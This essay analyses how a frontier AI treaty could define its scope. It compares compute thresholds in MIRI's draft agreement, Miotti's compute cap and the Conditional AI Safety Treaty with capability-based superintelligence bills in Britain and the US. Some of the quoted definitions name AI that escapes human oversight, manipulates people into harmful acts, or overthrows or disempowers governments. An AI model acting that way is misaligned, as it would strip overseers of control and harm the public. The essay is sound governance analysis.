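# Scope of a frontier AI treaty: separating general-purpose and agentic systems from narrow AI

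## What a scope clause has to do, and the terms it uses

A scope clause in a treaty or law defines which systems, activities or developers the rest of the text covers. Any treaty to limit frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, will need one. Most people who work on such treaties want the clause to cover systems that could cause harm on a very large scale and exclude image recognition, spellcheckers and medical software.

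An existing US definition shows why a scope clause is hard to write. Title 15 of the US Code describes artificial intelligence as a "machine-based system" that can, for objectives people have set, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This is broad enough to cover both a future system that outperforms every human expert and a spellchecker. A person gives the spellchecker an objective (find the misspelled words), and it makes recommendations that change a document.

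In September 2026 President Trump made the overlap official by signing Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". The new term keeps the old statutory meaning, as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, so for the US executive branch it includes spellcheckers. Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that the order changes terminology but not the reach of existing statutes. The order also directs the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to propose a new legal definition. Around the start of December, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence, and a ban that used the order's current definition would cover spellcheckers too.

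### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

The spellchecker is a case of over-inclusion, where a rule covers something its drafters did not mean to cover. Under-inclusion is when a rule misses something they did mean to cover. Fixing one tends to cause the other. For example, if drafters exempt "software for correcting text", a developer with a very capable model has a reason to describe it that way.

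National laws have this problem too. Legislatures tolerate it because they can amend a bad definition, and a regulator can use discretion in the meantime. Treaty drafters can rely less on either remedy.

A treaty binds only the states that agree to it, and the two that matter most here, the United States and China, are rivals. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the United Nations' scientific panel on AI that the United States holds roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%. A treaty without both would leave out most of the activity it was meant to limit. The AI100 project draws the same conclusion in Kommersant's Russian-language article *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* ("Five-year cycle of AI safety talks has brought no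 progress", 2026). An over-inclusive clause gives either government a reason to refuse, since it would put ordinary industry under foreign scrutiny. If the clause is under-inclusive, each government has reason to suspect that the other will build the systems it leaves out.

The parties also have to check on each other, and foreign inspectors can see only what the treaty allows, whereas a domestic regulator can demand a company's records. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. How far that holds depends partly on the scope clause. Counting the chips in a data center is easier than measuring how general a model is, and even a well-written definition will produce disputes if two hostile inspectors would apply it differently.

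The last difficulty is that a definition can go out of date. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" and set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon passed it. Officials had to revise the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still grew steadily less effective. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, gives this as an example of "governance misspecification", in which lawmakers regulate a proxy that gradually stops matching the thing they care about. The United States could revise its threshold on its own, but under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment to a treaty binds only the parties that accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. AI is also advancing faster than computers did in the 1990s. In July 2026 the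 UN panel estimated that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months.

### The basic terms

A model is the trained network, a very large set of numbers that turns inputs into outputs. A system is the model plus the software, tools and interface around it. Drafters have to choose between the two words carefully because one model can be part of thousands of systems. For example, the spellchecker in a new word processor may be a small piece of software that sends text to a very large model hosted elsewhere. A clause about models would then cover the large model, but drafters would still have to decide whether to cover the spellchecker.

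Narrow AI means a system built for one task or a few related tasks, such as recognizing images or transcribing speech. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many products. Plenty of software is hard to classify as either, such as a medical model that reads every kind of scan, drafts the report and answers the patient's questions.

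An agentic system, or AI agent, pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions with little human direction. Whether a system is agentic often depends more on how it is set up than on the model it uses. The same model can answer one question in a chat window or, given a web browser and a command line, work unattended for hours.

Frontier AI means general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. This relative definition is awkward in a legal text because a model can drop out of the category without changing, when a competitor releases a better one. The US government has a category of "covered frontier models" under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, but officials designate them by a classified process, as Tanner and colleagues describe, so another state could not copy the category into a treaty.

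Superintelligence usually means AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Legal drafts word it differently, and the differences matter.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. For the common kind of language model a rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

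Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Post-training is any training after that first large run, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and a scoring rule rewards success. Post-training can make a model much more capable, so drafters who count compute have to specify whether to include the compute used for it.

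### Words without settled meanings

These definitions are serviceable, but a treaty negotiator could not assume that the other side shares them. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* collects 101 definitions for 69 terms that writers have coined for advanced AI. They fall into four groups, which describe advanced AI by its form, the route by which developers would reach it, its effects on society, or particular dangerous capabilities. The review finds that "foundation model", "generative AI" and "frontier AI" often lack clear distinctions, and that people use them interchangeably. Yet such terms already matter in law and diplomacy. "General-purpose AI" is a central category of the European Union's AI Act, and "frontier AI" was the subject of the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit.

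Definitions of AI vary partly because people need them for different purposes. Researchers want to mark out a field of science, social scientists want to study effects, and regulators want something they can enforce. The review cites Krafft and colleagues, who found that AI researchers tend to prefer definitions based on technical function, while policymakers tend to prefer definitions based on likeness to human performance. It also cites Murdick and others, who found that the choice of definition for "AI research" changes which country appears to be ahead. This second finding should particularly worry treaty drafters, because a government deciding whether to accept a limit will want to know whether it is ahead or behind, and the answer may depend on how the treaty defines its terms.

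"Superintelligence" is the clearest current example. The industry uses the word for an intellect beyond the best human minds in virtually every field, which mostly does not exist yet. The executive order uses it for all AI. Giella reports that Representative Ted Lieu of California would reserve it for frontier language models that have reached or are near the industry's standard. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Depending on the definition, a US–China agreement on "super intelligence" could cover nearly all modern software or almost nothing now on sale.

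Courts will not necessarily ask experts what a vague term means. In many jurisdictions, judges give legal words their ordinary meaning, which, according to the review, may differ from what "frontier AI" means to specialists. Similarly, under the Vienna Convention, treaty interpreters start from the ordinary meaning in context and use a special meaning only if the parties intended one. Drafters who want a technical meaning therefore have to write it into the treaty.

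### Five places to draw the line

Proposals differ mainly in which property of an AI system decides whether the treaty applies.

- Training compute. The clause sets a threshold, a number of operations above which a duty or ban applies. It may add carve-outs, which are express exemptions for named activities that the number would otherwise catch.
- Capability. What counts is what the system can do, such as carrying out a cyberattack or outperforming human experts, or the outcome it could bring about. Someone has to test for this, and for a ban on development the test has to come before the system is finished.
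- Generality. Here the drafters describe in words how wide a range of tasks a model must handle, and narrow tools fall outside because their range is small.
- Autonomy. The clause turns on how far a system acts without human direction, so a model that only answers questions and an agent that runs a company's servers could get different treatment.
- Use. The treaty covers AI of every kind and attaches duties to what people do with it, in a hospital or a weapon, say. No exemption for narrow AI is needed, or offered.

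A clause can combine several of these. According to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, regulators usually do better with definitions based on a technology's capabilities or its effects on society. That is sensible advice for a regulator who can inspect a finished product, but it is less clearly right for a treaty meant to prevent some products from being completed.

### Where negotiations stand in December 2026

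No binding treaty limits frontier AI. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights is legally binding but does not limit AI development. The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, is a proposal from outside government. This autumn, governments have produced two political statements.

The office of Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on September 21, signed by leaders and ministers from about twenty countries and by the President of the European Commission. The signatories ask companies for safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment, and governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when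 capability thresholds are crossed". The text does not define a frontier AI model or set a capability threshold. Its wording is also inconsistent. The opening warns about "frontier AI models", but the demand for mandatory testing is addressed simply to "companies", and the principle of human control applies to "AI" in general. Read literally, the testing demand would apply even to companies that make spellcheckers. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, Japan and India were not among the first signatories.

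The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government has published in full, followed on November 9. Nine states signed it: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. So did nine companies, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, growing autonomy, and loss of control. Developers of frontier models promise to have means of shutting a model down, including during training and internal use, so the text covers activities well before any public release. It too leaves "frontier model" undefined. Two of the companies that signed are Black Forest Labs, best known for image generators, and Synthesia, best known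 for video presenters. The declaration doesn't make clear whether either is a "developer of frontier models" and so has promised anything about shutdown. That matters little in a voluntary statement, but it would be the first question a company's lawyers asked about a treaty.

The AI "accord" that the press also reported in late September was not an agreement between states. Trump signed it at the White House with executives from companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, according to the Associated Press (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies agreed to internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the results. These steps are voluntary, though Trump called the accord "morally binding".

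The US and China have made some progress on AI, but none on limiting its development. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the two governments agreed at their September summit on a channel for AI-related incidents and an AI dialogue in November, but made no major breakthrough. After the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That understanding depends on how AI is used, so it would apply to a narrow targeting program as much as to a frontier model.

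Kratsios, speaking for the United States, told the UN Security Council on September 23 that governments should avoid new international governance structures that could constrain innovation, according to Wiley Rein's summary. China is building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the European Union has renewed its push for a global pact since Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in November. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to broker an agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance next meets in New York in May 2027.

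## The case for a training-compute limit with exemptions

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to cap the computing anyone may use to train an AI model, and to exempt activities that an international body considers safe. The authors work on MIRI's Technical Governance Team. Their draft, first published in November 2025, has fifteen articles with commentary and is among the most detailed written for a treaty of this kind. The United States and China would jointly run the agreement, and other countries would join. It aims to prevent superintelligence, for decades if necessary, while people keep using the AI they already have.

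### Why limit compute

The authors would prefer a limit based on what the trained model can do, but they write that nobody can confidently predict this before training. Testing the model afterwards would be too late for their purposes, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones. Inspectors can tell fairly easily whether chips are training a new model. It is much harder to tell whether they are running an existing model to do dangerous research, and the authors are unsure how well anyone could. If the developer has released the model for download, nobody can take it back.

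A developer can estimate a training run's compute before it begins, and inspectors can check the estimate against physical equipment. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, which are expensive and come from few suppliers. NVIDIA designs most of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need.

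A numerical limit also leaves less to argue about than a description does. The paper cites as precedent the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons without having to agree on what made a bomb dangerous.

The cap is also meant to exempt most narrow AI without a separate rule, on the grounds that, as of mid-2025, more general and capable models took correspondingly larger training runs. If that holds, most narrow systems fall below it because their training runs are small, and officials have to consider a model's purpose only when someone wants to exceed the cap.

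### The definition of AI

Article II defines AI as a computational system whose tasks require "cognition, planning, learning, or taking actions", whether in the physical world, among people or on computer networks. It also includes systems that cope with unpredictable conditions or improve with experience. The definition is adapted from the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US Senate bill by Chuck Grassley that would protect people who report problems with AI. A broad definition does little harm in a whistleblower bill, but it is more of a problem in a treaty that contains bans. The accompanying notes describe the definition as "possibly too broad" and call for further refinement to make clear that it does not apply to "obviously-safe computer systems such as spellcheck or image recognition systems".

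They have not yet made that refinement. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version that accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same admission. One reason to leave the definition broad is that AI may change form. If the treaty banned only machine learning, researchers would have an incentive to look for a route to superintelligence that fell outside the ban.

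Very little in the draft applies to a system merely because it is AI, so the breadth of its definition of AI matters less than it first seems to. The duties concern training runs, chips and research. Article II defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" by gradient-based or other learning methods. Training an image recognizer therefore counts, and the rules that apply depend on the size of the run. Neither this definition nor the definition of AI depends on how general the system is.

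Article II is the one provision that could create problems for a company with a narrow product. It presumes that any AI development that breaks the training limits without authorization aims to create superintelligence, which the draft defines by the ability to destroy humanity. The article provides no way to rebut this presumption. Read literally, it would apply to a firm that exceeded the limit while training a very large image recognizer.

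### The thresholds

Below 10²² FLOP, which the draft calls the Monitored Threshold, a developer needs no permission and files no report.

For a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer's government must report the run in advance to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would administer the agreement. The report includes all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site must both approve the run in writing. The developer may use only techniques on the draft's AI Technique Whitelist. If the model shows worrying capabilities, the technical body can order a pause. These rules apply to narrow models as well as chatbots. A company training a large model to read X-rays would have to let the technical body's staff examine patient records, under supervision, with a log of who looked at what and protections against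 copying.

The draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, the Strict Threshold. By the rule of thumb for language models, training a model with 1 billion parameters on about 1.7 trillion tokens takes 10²² FLOP, and training one with 10 billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens takes 10²⁴ FLOP, which reaches the threshold.

The draft also has a rule to stop developers from lowering their totals by switching to less precise number formats, such as 8-bit, which let chips do more operations per second. Developers must count operations either in the format they used or as the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

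The proposal sets the ban slightly below the state of the art of August 2025. For comparison, it cites DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. It argues that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and that setting the limit too high could do enormous harm. The lower limit is also meant as a buffer against better algorithms. Past arms treaties have also set limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships.

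The buffer may already be gone. The authors cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that rate has held, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in December 2026 would be roughly as capable as one trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in August 2025, which is more than DeepSeek-V3 used. The authors write that models trained at the limit will be more capable, "potentially much more", by the time an agreement takes effect. They add that negotiators can change the draft's figures, many of which they describe as guesses.

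Post-training has its own, lower limit of 10²³ FLOP, mainly to cover models that exist before the agreement does. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many are free to download. The authors say governments cannot realistically stop people from using these models but can stop them from modifying the models heavily.

Article II treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, with no exception for narrow models. A company with an existing speech recognizer could therefore retrain it with at most 10²³ FLOP, while a competitor starting from scratch could seek approval for a run ten times as large. This cap applies to each post-training run, and neither Article II nor Article IV has an explicit rule for adding successive runs together. Inspectors would have to approve every run above 10²² FLOP, so they could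 refuse a series that looked like evasion, but the text does not require them to.

### What sixteen chips can do

A limit on training is hard to enforce if anyone can train in secret. Article V therefore requires owners to place any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity in a declared facility, where inspectors can monitor it. The figure is based partly on how long such a cluster would take to reach each threshold.

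An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with 8-bit numbers (the FP8 format). In practice chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the authors assume 50% utilization, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen chips then deliver:

16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

Dividing each threshold by this speed gives the time needed:

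10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about 7.3 days

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or about 2 years

A group with the largest cluster allowed without a declaration could cross the monitored threshold in about a week, but would have to run it continuously for two years to reach the banned level. The authors consider a run that long somewhat impractical, as they intend.

Hobbyists are a long way from either figure. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. According to MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the draft, an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. On the same assumptions about efficiency, a single home computer would therefore need between one and three years to reach even 10²² FLOP, so nobody will do that by accident.

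Small narrow models are outside the training rules for the same reason. Training a spellchecker with 100 million parameters on 100 billion tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the rule of thumb, or about an hour on the sixteen chips. A company could make this run 160 times larger and still not have to report it.

Limiting the size of unmonitored clusters would do little, however, to prevent post-training violations. At the same speed, sixteen chips reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days. Someone with undeclared but legal hardware could therefore download a powerful existing model and give it more post-training than the draft permits.

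A lower limit on cluster size would help, but the authors doubt that governments could enforce one. They think inspectors could easily find data centers with 100,000 chips and could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and they expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The 16-chip limit is already ambitious, though they would consider lowering it to eight.

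The cluster rule also affects some people who never train large models. MIRI notes that sixteen H100s is about what a well-funded university lab has. A lab with twenty-four would have to put them under monitoring even if it trained only small models to classify galaxies, because Article V's threshold is based on the amount of hardware, whatever the hardware is used for. The lab would still own the chips, and if they had to move to a larger data center, its researchers could use them remotely. Article VII softens the rule further by letting inspectors adjust their methods to how likely a site is to do AI work.

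MIRI's 2026 versions change little of this. The *Summary* repeats all three training thresholds and the sixteen-chip limit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a shorter paper under the same title in the proceedings of a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, again with the 10²² and 10²⁴ thresholds. The 2026 revision of the full draft adds a memory test that the version published with the book lacked. It covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of total accelerator memory, the amount in sixteen H100s, even if the cluster is slow. NVIDIA's H20, for example, a chip designed for the Chinese market, has 96 gigabytes of memory but only about 15% of an H100's speed. An owner could keep more than a hundred H20s undeclared under the speed test alone, but only thirteen once the memory test is added.

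### Carve-outs for large narrow models

Some narrow models take more than 10²² FLOP to train. Under Article IV(4), the technical body "may authorize specific carveouts" for them. The examples are self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations, and the Director-General can add any other activity he or she deems safe. The United States and China, as the first members of the agreement's Executive Council, could each veto a carve-out. A carve-out can create a presumption that inspectors will approve a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. It can also lift the ban on a run above 10²⁴ FLOP, with the technical body overseeing the training.

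Under Article IV(4) of the draft, the technical body "may" create exemptions but doesn't have to. A carmaker that needs 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a driving system therefore has no right to an exemption, and the ban applies until the body creates one.

The carve-outs are also defined by field of activity, not by properties of the model. MIRI's *Summary* describes them as "narrow safety or medical purposes", but the word "narrow" does not appear in Article IV(4). A company could train a model on the whole medical literature and a large part of the web, producing one that writes software as well as it diagnoses skin conditions. The article leaves open whether that model would count as "medical technology". Inspectors would have some protection against misleading labels, because they can see the code and data for runs above 10²². But they would still have to decide how much general ability a medical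 model may have, and Article IV provides no standard for this.

With generality left out of the main rule, the drafters don't have to decide whether a small model is general or narrow, and most models are small. They still have to decide this for the models large enough to worry about.

### The permission for narrow research

A fixed compute limit works only if a given amount of compute continues to produce about the same capability. The paper therefore proposes restricting research on better algorithms as well. It acknowledges that this is controversial and "normally a bad idea", but gives several reasons for it. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, governments would have to monitor ever smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The paper cites an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models,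 cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Finally, someone might find an approach other than deep learning that needs far less compute.

Article VIII is meant to impose this restriction without stopping work on narrow AI. It covers only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or undermine verification. Application-specific research that "does not advance general cognitive capabilities" is "permitted and encouraged", and the examples include medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science, climate modeling and robotics for specific tasks. This is the draft's clearest protection for narrow AI, and unlike the exemptions in Article IV, it takes effect without a further decision.

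The first restricted item is improvements to "methods for training general-purpose AI systems" that would significantly raise capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute required. Article II defines twenty terms, including the H100-equivalent, but not "general-purpose AI systems" or "general cognitive capabilities", the term on which the permission depends. The gap is more serious here than it would be in Article IV, because the research restriction has no threshold to fall back on. An experiment on two chips can be restricted if it leads to a better training method. Lawyers would have to start from the ordinary meaning of "general-purpose", on which AI researchers do not agree.

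The history of the transformer shows how hard the line would be to apply. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 in a paper about machine translation, which most people would call a specific application. An official reviewing the proposal could reasonably have permitted it, yet it became one of the most important advances in general-purpose AI. The reverse mistake is just as easy. A method for training protein models with less data might also work for language models, and a cautious official could restrict it for that reason even if its inventors cared only about proteins.

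Other items on the restricted list, such as the design of faster or more efficient AI chips, are not limited to general-purpose AI. Article II's definition of AI chips includes NPUs, the small AI processors found in many phones and laptops, so the restriction as written could reach an engineer trying to make a phone's camera software use less battery. The opening words of Article VIII would probably protect that engineer, since the work hardly advances superintelligence. The treaty leaves a more precise definition of AI chips to an annex.

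### Two other compute treaties

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a simpler and in some ways harsher version of the same idea, with two thresholds. States would regulate systems above a Danger Threshold of 10²¹ FLOP, and developers would have to show that they followed safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. States would prohibit systems above a Moratorium Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. Its definition of AI is even broader than MIRI's. One of the definition's six parts closely resembles the US statutory definition, so it covers spellcheckers too.

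Miotti's treaty has the same upper threshold as MIRI's draft but bans more. MIRI's draft would stop new training and let people keep using existing models, while Miotti's would also require states to prohibit deploying, transferring, possessing or using anything above the threshold. Its lower threshold is a tenth of MIRI's, and sixteen H100s would cross it in less than 18 hours. The comparison is approximate because Miotti's treaty defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, while most large models now train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and it has no rule for converting between them.

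This treaty has no exemption for narrow AI. A weather model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP would be banned, just as a chatbot would. The treaty uses generality only to extend the ban, by also requiring states to prohibit artificial general intelligence at any level of compute. It defines artificial general intelligence as human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks "without being constrained to a narrow or specific domain". A system confined to one domain would fall outside that prohibition but would still have to stay below the compute cap.

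Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. The paper reviews earlier treaty proposals, whose thresholds ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Existing and proposed laws used higher figures. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports above 10²⁶. The paper leaves the treaty's threshold to national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. They would also decide how to calculate it and could add other measures.

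Scholefield and colleagues treat compute as an "initial filter" for finding models that deserve a closer look. Crossing the threshold triggers audits of the model and its developer. If the institutes find the risk unacceptable, the state must pause development. The treaty is meant for advanced general-purpose AI and places no requirements on models below the threshold. It does not expressly exempt narrow models above the threshold, but such a model would be audited and, if it was harmless, its developer could continue.

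| Proposal | Oversight begins | Ban | Narrow AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | New training above 10²⁴; post-training above 10²³ | Free below 10²²; carve-outs possible above it |
| Miotti | 10²¹ FLOP | Development, possession and use above 10²⁴ | Free below 10²¹; no carve-out above it |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Safety institutes choose | No automatic ban; pause if risk is unacceptable | Free below the threshold; same audits above it |

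The Conditional AI Safety Treaty also challenges MIRI's case for limiting compute, which starts from the premise that nobody can predict what a model will be able to do. Under the conditional treaty, nobody would have to predict this, because the institutes would test the model at intervals during training and stop training if the results were bad. If such tests worked, a treaty could let large narrow models proceed and halt only the dangerous ones.

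Scholefield and her co-authors acknowledged in 2025 that nobody yet knew how to make evaluations valid, reliable and comprehensive, and they quoted the British institute's statement that its tests could not certify a system as safe. MIRI's draft also uses tests, but only between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, where a missed danger should be smaller. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, MIRI does not want to depend on tests, and it accepts that the ban will stop some harmless models unless they are exempted.

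## The case for banning by capability or outcome

MIRI's draft limits compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it exists. Other drafters would rather define the ban by the danger it is meant to prevent. Governments worry about frontier AI because it may become able to overpower them, so on this view a ban should describe that ability and exempt every system without it. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, argues that such a ban would not affect specialized AI.

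Banning by capability or outcome has advantages over a compute limit. A program that only reads X-rays cannot overthrow a government, however much compute its maker uses, so the maker needs no exemption. The carmaker that had to wait for a carve-out under MIRI's draft could go ahead. Better algorithms don't weaken the rule either. If someone learned to build a dangerous model with a hundredth of today's compute, the model could fall below a compute limit, but a ban based on what it can do would still cover it.

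The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is an encouraging precedent. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that suit that purpose. The treaty therefore covers poisons invented after 1993 but not the chlorine at a waterworks. It also lists particular chemicals so that inspectors know what to look for. But chemists can measure how toxic a substance is, whereas nobody has a comparable way to measure an AI system's ability to overpower a state.

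### How the texts define superintelligence

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, a private member's bill, in the British Parliament on September 8, 2026. Such bills rarely become law. ControlAI wrote it with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The definition of superintelligence in ControlAI's published draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, is almost identical to the one that Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes from the bill as introduced. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to back the bill, but the government replied that it was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026), *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government is open to narrower measures against national security risks, according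 to Figueiredo (2026), *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3 and unveiled the bill on September 23. The Associated Press considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The Republicans have since lost both chambers, but unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors would have to introduce it again.

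The sponsors changed the definition between the two dates. The earlier wording comes from their own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar). The later wording comes from the bill text as described in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

| Text | What makes a system superintelligent |
|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | Cognitive performance so far above the human level that the system could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity |
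| British bill (ControlAI) | The ability to seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police |
| US bill, September 3 (Sanders and Casar) | Capabilities that "match or exceed" human ones "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or the ability to disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" |
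| US bill, September 23 (Stan) | Better cognitive performance than humans in most domains or tasks, or the ability to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

MIRI's definition is the hardest to meet. An AI that could take control of every government but had no means of killing everyone would not clearly qualify. This gap has little practical effect, because the draft's presumption about unauthorized training means inspectors never have to apply the definition to a particular model.

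The change in the American bill matters more. The September 3 wording would have banned a system that matched people across a broad range of tasks, while the September 23 wording required it to be better than people in most domains. "Human cognitive performance" could still mean an average adult's performance or that of the best specialist in each field. A model might draft contracts better than nearly everyone and still be worse than a good contract lawyer. The September 3 summary also covered any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the banned capabilities, which would stop a developer from keeping a model legal by skipping the last few weeks of post-training.

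The British definition doesn't compare AI with humans or require it to have broad abilities. A specialized cyberweapon that could shut down police and army communications across the country would arguably qualify, even if it could do nothing else. Most people would probably be glad to see such a weapon banned, but its inclusion means the bill protects specialized AI only when it is harmless, which is less protection than ControlAI promises.

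Section 32 of ControlAI's draft would oblige the British government to seek a worldwide ban on superintelligence, with restrictions on its precursors and arrangements for verification. However, the draft's definition would be awkward to use in a treaty because it refers to the security of the United Kingdom. If negotiators changed this to the security of any party, the definition would cover military AI that one party built to defeat another's armed forces, and the United States and China would both have reason to object. MIRI's definition avoids this problem because it refers to humanity as a whole.

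Sobel has also backed an amendment with another definition. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, it describes AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Because the definition uses "and", a court could require all three abilities before applying the clause.

### The lawyer's objection

A standard objection among lawyers is that nobody can apply a ban based on capability or outcome until the outcome is near. To convict someone of building a system that could overthrow the government, a prosecutor has to prove that the system could do it. The prosecutor can't prove this while the model is weak, and by the time the proof is available, the dangerous model already exists and prosecution may not help much.

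A company planning a training run also could not tell from any of these definitions whether the resulting model would be illegal, although criminal law is supposed to make clear in advance what it forbids. Any developer could sincerely say that it didn't expect its next model to be able to destroy humanity, even if the model turned out to have that ability. The problem is worse between states, because a government that suspected a rival would have to prove that the rival's model had an ability the government's own experts had never seen demonstrated.

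Legislators usually ban things that people can identify. When the US Congress restricted assault weapons in 1994, it named particular models and listed features, such as bayonet mounts and flash suppressors, rather than prohibiting rifles "capable of mass murder". A police officer could apply the list by looking at a gun. Manufacturers soon got around it by selling very similar rifles without the listed features.

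Supporters of a capability ban can reply that the British and American bills both restrict abilities that the bills treat as steps toward superintelligence. They can add that the British bill and MIRI's draft use presumptions to make the case easier to prove, and that the American bill would immediately halt work on the largest systems, before anyone decides how dangerous they are.

### Banning the steps toward it

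ControlAI's draft requires the home secretary to specify four "ASI precursor skills": attacking computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as biological weapons. Each counts only if the system can do it "independently", with no meaningful human control over the steps that matter.

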